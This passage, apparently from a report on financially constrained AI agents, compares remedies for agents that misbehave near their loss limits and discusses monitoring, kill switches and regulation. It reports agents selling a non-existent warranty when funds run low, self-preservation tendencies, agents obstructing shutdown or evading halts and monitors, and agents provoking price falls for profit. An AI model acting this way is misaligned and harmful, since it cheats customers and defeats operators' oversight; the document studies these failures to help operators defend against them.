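If the operator hides the rule from the agent, the agent can't make useful adjustments in response to it, such as saving money or asking for help in time. The agent may also learn about the rule partway through its work, from an email or a contract, and then switch at a point that nobody tested. Concealment could also make the operator's later promises less believable, including a promise that asking for help won't lead to replacement.

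As a compromise, the operator can tell the agent its balance, the stopping rule and the permitted ways to respond, but leave out dramatic language about replacement. The operator can then compare this version with the original at the same balances to see whether the wording was causing the misconduct.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Cause it addresses | Evidence | New risk |
|---|---|---|---|
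| Larger penalty taken from the budget | None, once the loss exceeds the budget | Calculation | The operator believes the problem is solved |
| Counting the full loss in the agent's score | Limited liability | Calculation | Losses that nobody has measured |
| Bonus for a safe alternative | Limited liability | Proof by Jarne Ornia and colleagues | Less useful work, or a reason to stay near the floor |
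| Longer horizon | Little left to earn | Calculation and an approximate rule | Hoarding, and a stronger motive to avoid dismissal |
| No action that could lose more than the balance | Limited liability | Calculation | Missed chances to recover |
| Gradual loss of authority | Losing everything at one point | Calculation | A failing agent stays in business longer |
| Reserve for winding down | Debts left to others | Calculation | Idle money and unnecessary closures |
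| Stated fallback | No action that meets the limit | Calculation | A poorly chosen rule produces its own jump |
| Asking for help | No safe way out | Calculation | Too many requests, or too few if asking counts as failure |
| Risk-averse training | Attraction to long shots | Mixed results in four open models | Over-caution, small thefts and short-term thinking |
| Warning in the prompt | Expecting to get away with misconduct | 20 runs with a weak effect | A further threat of dismissal |
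| Persona vector | Tendency towards self-preservation | Three small models, with a large effect in one | Damaged output |
| Silence about dismissal | Knowledge of the threat | No direct test by Lu and colleagues | No useful adjustment, and a late switch if the agent finds out |

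## Setting conditions for deployment and monitoring

An operator who has applied these remedies still has to decide whether the agent may start work, how much it may lose, and when a person should step in.

### The decision to deploy

Before the agent handles real money, the operator should have a list of every rule that can end the agent's activity, the agent's rate of harmful actions at balances above and below the point where its behaviour is predicted to change, and an estimate of how often its balance will fall that low in the course of business. If the agent shares a market or a lender with other agents, the operator also needs results from testing them together. A vendor's general safety evaluation can't replace this evidence, because the balance at which the agent's behaviour changes depends on the operator's own fees, deadlines and stopping rules.

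An agent's limits should depend on the damage it could do. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a US bank regulator, takes this view in a framework for its examiners. The OCC (2026) notes that a simple program that can start payments could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps to draft internal documents.

Software outside the agent should enforce a maximum order size, a maximum daily loss and a list of permitted accounts. Danielsson and Uthemann argue that people cannot effectively oversee AI that works at machine speed. A limit that depends on someone noticing a problem may suit an agent that places two orders a day for a shop, but not a trading agent.

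The operator should also name the people who may suspend the agent and the people who may restart it. Their pay should not depend on the agent's profits, and they need a way to block its account directly at the bank, at any hour.

### Losses beyond the budget

When an agent loses more than its budget, the operator, an insurer or outsiders bear the excess. Danielsson and Uthemann note that the rewards and punishments that work on people have little effect on a program that pursues only its objective, so liability is useful only if it falls on someone who can change or stop the agent.

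Even without a specific rule, courts may hold companies responsible for what their AI agents do. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The case was a small claim, and the decision doesn't bind other courts.

An operator can still avoid much of the liability by putting the agent in a separate company with little capital. If that company has $500 and the agent causes a loss of $2,000, suppliers and customers bear $1,500 of it. The operator's liability is then limited too, so it has little reason to stop the agent from gambling. Anyone who trades with such an agent should ask for a guarantee or insurance that covers the largest loss its permissions allow. New EU product liability rules cover software that reaches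 the market after 9 December 2026. But they compensate people for injury, damaged property and lost data, so they wouldn't help a supplier with an unpaid invoice.

### Warning signs for a shop

The shop agent that the assessor tested at eleven balances pays $20 a day in fees and earns about $10. Suppose a company runs the shop as a convenience for its staff and tops the account up to $500 on the first of each month. The company also extends the agent's term every day, so the agent always has ten days left, as in the test.

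At balances of $120 and above, the agent charged for the non-existent warranty in 6 of 250 runs (2.4%, 95% interval 1.1% to 5.1%). At $90 and below, it did so in 73 of 200 runs (36.5%). If the company will accept at most one bad ten-day period in 20, or 5%, the upper limit of 5.1% is slightly too high even at $120 and above. If another 150 runs at those balances included four harmful ones, the upper limit would fall to 4.5%. The company should fix the number of extra runs in advance.

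If the agent passes, the company has to keep the balance above $120. A transfer takes two days to arrive, so the alarm has to go off at a higher balance. The largest two-day fall in the shop's records is $80, which suggests an alarm at $200.

A reverse stress test, which works backwards from failure to its possible causes, shows that an alarm at $200 is too low. Two days without sales would cost $40 in fees and a refund on the shop's most expensive item would cost $90, which together would take the balance from $200 to $70. The alarm therefore has to be at $250, and software should block any order that would take the balance below that. In a typical month the balance reaches $250 after 25 days, so the company might as well add money twice a month.

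| Warning sign | Level | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Bank balance minus unpaid bills | $250, or about 12 days of fees with no sales | Send money, and buy no stock until it arrives |
| Bank balance minus unpaid bills | $120 | A person approves every charge to a customer |
| Average size of the last five orders | Well above the test average at the same balance | Hold the next order for approval |
| Messages about closure or dismissal | Any, while the balance is comfortable | Find out what the agent believes about its position |
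| Difference between the agent's accounts and the bank's | Any that nobody can explain | Suspend the agent's payments and review its past charges |
| Charge for something not in the catalogue | One | Refund it and withdraw the agent's right to charge |
| New model version or new instructions | Any | Repeat the test before release |

The company should measure the agent's risk-taking in dollars rather than as a share of its balance. A $30 order is 6% of a $500 balance and 25% of a $120 balance, so an alarm based on the share would go off as the balance fell, even if the agent's ordering hadn't changed. Suppose the agent's orders in the tests averaged $30 at a given balance, with a standard deviation of $10. If orders are independent and roughly normal, the average of five will exceed $43 by chance about once in 550 checks, so $43 is a reasonable level for the alarm.

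The agent's balance is the most useful warning sign because it changes before the agent's behaviour does. Larger orders appear only as the behaviour changes, and a false charge only after a customer has lost money.

Each action also gives the agent something new to avoid. An agent that knows it can't buy stock when its balance is below $250 might delay a refund or sell a false warranty when it has $260. The company should therefore repeat the test under the new rules, at balances such as $300, $260, $240 and $200.

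### Monitoring the distance from a safe region

Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, propose a more general kind of warning based on viability theory, a branch of mathematics that studies whether a system can stay within set limits as it changes. Their software, RiskGate, calculates margins for drift in the agent's transactions and tool use, unequal treatment of different groups, and stability. Each margin is 1 at its safest and 0 at its limit.

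A weighted average of the margins, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, gives a viability index between −1 and 1. The software fits a straight line to the last 50 values of the index. If the line is falling, the software divides the current value by the rate of fall to predict how long the index will take to reach zero. It can respond by tightening the agent's limits but never by loosening them, and it can stop the agent as a last resort.

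Marín and Chaudhary report no quantitative tests and leave measurement to later work. They reason through two attacks without running them, and compare the design with published lists of agent failures. Nobody yet knows how many failures the index would catch or how many false alarms it would raise.

The index can stay positive after the agent has crossed one of its limits. If the drift margin is −0.1 and the other two are 0.8, for example, the index is 0.35. RiskGate therefore also checks each margin separately. Marín and Chaudhary call the predicted time conservative because the agent may cross a single limit before the index reaches zero. But in that case the predicted time is too long, which is more dangerous for an operator than one that is too short.

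A straight-line forecast overstates the time left when a decline accelerates. Suppose the index starts at 0.55 and falls by 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05 in successive steps. It is then at 0.40, and a line fitted to those six values predicts that it will reach zero in another 13 steps. If the pattern continues, it will reach zero in 5. The software can warn that a curve fits much better than a line, but only when someone requests the longer analysis.

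A regime switch is even harder for this method to handle, because there may be no trend to extend. The shop agent behaved much the same at every balance from $500 down to $120, so an index based on its conduct would have stayed flat while the balance fell. None of the three margins measures money, so an operator would have to add one that does. Tightening can also backfire in a business, because if the software restricts what a struggling shop may buy, sales fall and the balance reaches the floor sooner.

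### Stopping an agent

US bank examiners have begun asking about kill switches in routine examinations, according to *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026). In *AI and financial stability*, Danielsson (2025) doubts that kill switches will work in finance. Other systems may depend on the AI, so shutting it down could do more harm than leaving it on. AIs at different firms may be interacting, and an AI may anticipate a shutdown and adapt to it. Trading halts have contained fast trading programs with narrow objectives, but Danielsson and Uthemann expect more capable agents to look for ways around them, such as moving to other markets.

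Much of this applies to a sudden stop, but a planned stop can be gradual. The operator of a shop could block new purchases on the first day, have staff answer customers from the second day, let open orders finish over a week and then close the account. In a market, the operator can cancel an agent's pending orders and leave its holdings with a human manager. In the earlier example of ten agents whose sales each lower the price by 1, a stop that forced all ten to sell would lower the price by 10, while a stop that only cancelled their orders would not lower it.

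A gradual stop doesn't resolve the worry about adaptation and may make it worse, because notice gives the agent time to obstruct the stop, as some agents in *SurvAIval* did. Notice also shortens the agent's horizon, and the coin game shows that an agent with little money and few rounds left has the most reason to gamble. The operator should therefore withdraw some permissions at once and without warning, including permission to make payments, send outside messages and access the agent's own settings, and let only harmless work wind down slowly.

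The replacement also has to work. A company can check this every few months by running the business for a day without the agent. If it can't do so, Danielsson's objection holds, and the company should give the agent less of the business to run before it needs to stop the agent.

### What existing rules require

Existing rules cover parts of this problem, mostly for banks, brokers and model developers. A shop or café falls outside nearly all of them.

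Supervisors use stress tests to estimate how much a bank would lose in a bad economy and whether it would have enough capital left. The scenario for the 2025 British test included a broad and severe macroeconomic stress, according to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026). Such a test doesn't require the bank to place an AI agent near the agent's own loss limit and observe its behaviour.

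British rules on reverse stress tests come closer, because they require banks to identify the circumstances that would make their business plans unviable. But the rules concern the bank's own failure, so an agent's budget matters only if the agent could bring down the whole bank. Applying the same method to a single agent, as in the shop example, is voluntary.

The EU's detailed rules on algorithmic trading, in force since 2018, require investment firms to test trading algorithms before using them and to check that they keep working in stressed markets. Each year a firm must test its systems with twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the previous six months. It must also have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. A trading agent may well be near its loss limit in a stressed market, but the rules don't require testers to vary that limit.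 The high-volume test shows whether a system can cope with the load, but gives little evidence about whether its policy will change.

In the US, the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2010 market access rule requires brokers to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital thresholds before they reach the market. The broker must control these checks itself. The rule limits losses whatever an AI agent's goal is. But if the agent must stop trading at a threshold, that threshold is itself a survival constraint, and the rule doesn't require a test of the agent's behaviour as it approaches it.

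In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US regulators replaced guidance from 2011 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It recommends testing, independent challenge and continued monitoring, and says banks should consider whether several models rely on the same data or assumptions. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing, and leaves banks to choose their own controls for them. The guidance sets no enforceable standards, although regulators can still act against unsafe practices. It therefore does not require a test near the constraint, and it does not cover language-model trading agents. At the same time, the regulators announced plans to request information on banks' use of agentic AI, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

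Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026), in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, reported in October that US regulators were already asking banks, without waiting for new rules, whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. In November, the OCC issued a framework for "super intelligence", the US government's new term for AI. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that a bank may record the circumstances that call for suspending an agent, test its arrangements for containing one, and monitor both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. An examiner could use those points to ask for results on how an agent behaves near bankruptcy or shutdown, but the framework creates no binding requirements.

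The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate their models (including by adversarial testing), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft and attack. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A developer could meet all of these duties without testing how an agent behaves when it is running someone else's shop and is about to run out of money. The developer doesn't know the shop's fees or stopping rules. The shop's operator knows them but doesn't have these duties.

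### Agents that profit from a crisis

An agent can be dangerous in a crisis even when its own survival is secure. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), quoted in Treasury Today, warns that trading models might learn that stress gives them more chances to profit and then act to make stress more likely. The Bank presents this as a possibility, not something it has observed.

A test that lowers an agent's budget would miss a well-funded agent that tries to make a price fall so it can profit. To check for this, an assessor could put a well-funded agent in a simulated market where it profits from a fall and its own orders can push the price down. If it sells more there than in a market where its orders don't affect the price, it may be trying to cause the fall.

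The Bank has since started work on the wider problem. Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that the Bank's simulations focus on herding by AI agents, which could amplify sales in a stressed market.

### Links between authorities' and firms' systems

Danielsson and Uthemann propose that financial authorities run their own AI systems and connect them directly to those of private firms. An authority considering an intervention could ask each firm's AI how it would respond, combine the answers, send the result back and repeat until the answers stopped changing. The Bank of England has already run a similar two-round exercise with human staff. Direct links could make such an exercise much faster and allow more rounds. A public register of AI systems would be a poor substitute for these links, but Danielsson and Uthemann also want firms to report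 to the authorities which systems they use in critical functions. That would help to find agents that share a model or a supplier.

An authority would learn more by running copies of the firms' agents in a simulated crisis than by asking the agents what they would do, because their answers may not match their behaviour. Sehwag and colleagues found such a mismatch when they compared models' answers with their actions under pressure.

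Sending back the combined answers also creates a risk that follows from Danielsson and Uthemann's own model. The combined answers are a precise public signal, and if they show that most agents intend to run, every agent that receives them has a reason to run too. Using copies of the agents that have no connection to live trading, and not sharing the results with the firms, would avoid this.

### Support that starts automatically

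Central banks usually decide case by case whether to lend in a crisis. Danielsson and Uthemann argue that this may be too slow when AI agents can turn a shock into a crisis within minutes or hours. They propose support that starts automatically when prices fall by a set amount. Agents that know about this support would have no reason to join in strategies that pay only if prices fall further.

In the run-or-stay model, suppose that all investors can exit, their private signals are very precise and a crisis occurs when resilience is below 0.4. If resilience is 0.3, everyone runs. If the central bank promises to cover the exit of a further 15% of investors, resilience rises to 0.45, so nobody runs and the central bank lends nothing.

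The main objection is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear the loss. If firms respond to the promise by keeping smaller reserves, their own resilience might fall from 0.3 to 0.2. The total would then be 0.35, everyone would run again, and the central bank would have to pay as well. The US thrifts of the 1980s had a similar incentive.

Danielsson expects a well-designed trigger to keep moral hazard low, but accepts that firms could exploit a badly designed one. Suppose an agent has 10 units of an asset to sell at a price of 91, and each sale lowers the price by 1. Selling all 10 would normally bring in 865. If the central bank buys without limit at 90 once the price reaches 90, the agent can sell one unit at 91 and the other nine to the central bank for a total of 901, which gives it a reason to start the fall. If the central bank instead lent against the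 asset at a high interest rate, the agent would bear any loss and most of that gain would disappear.
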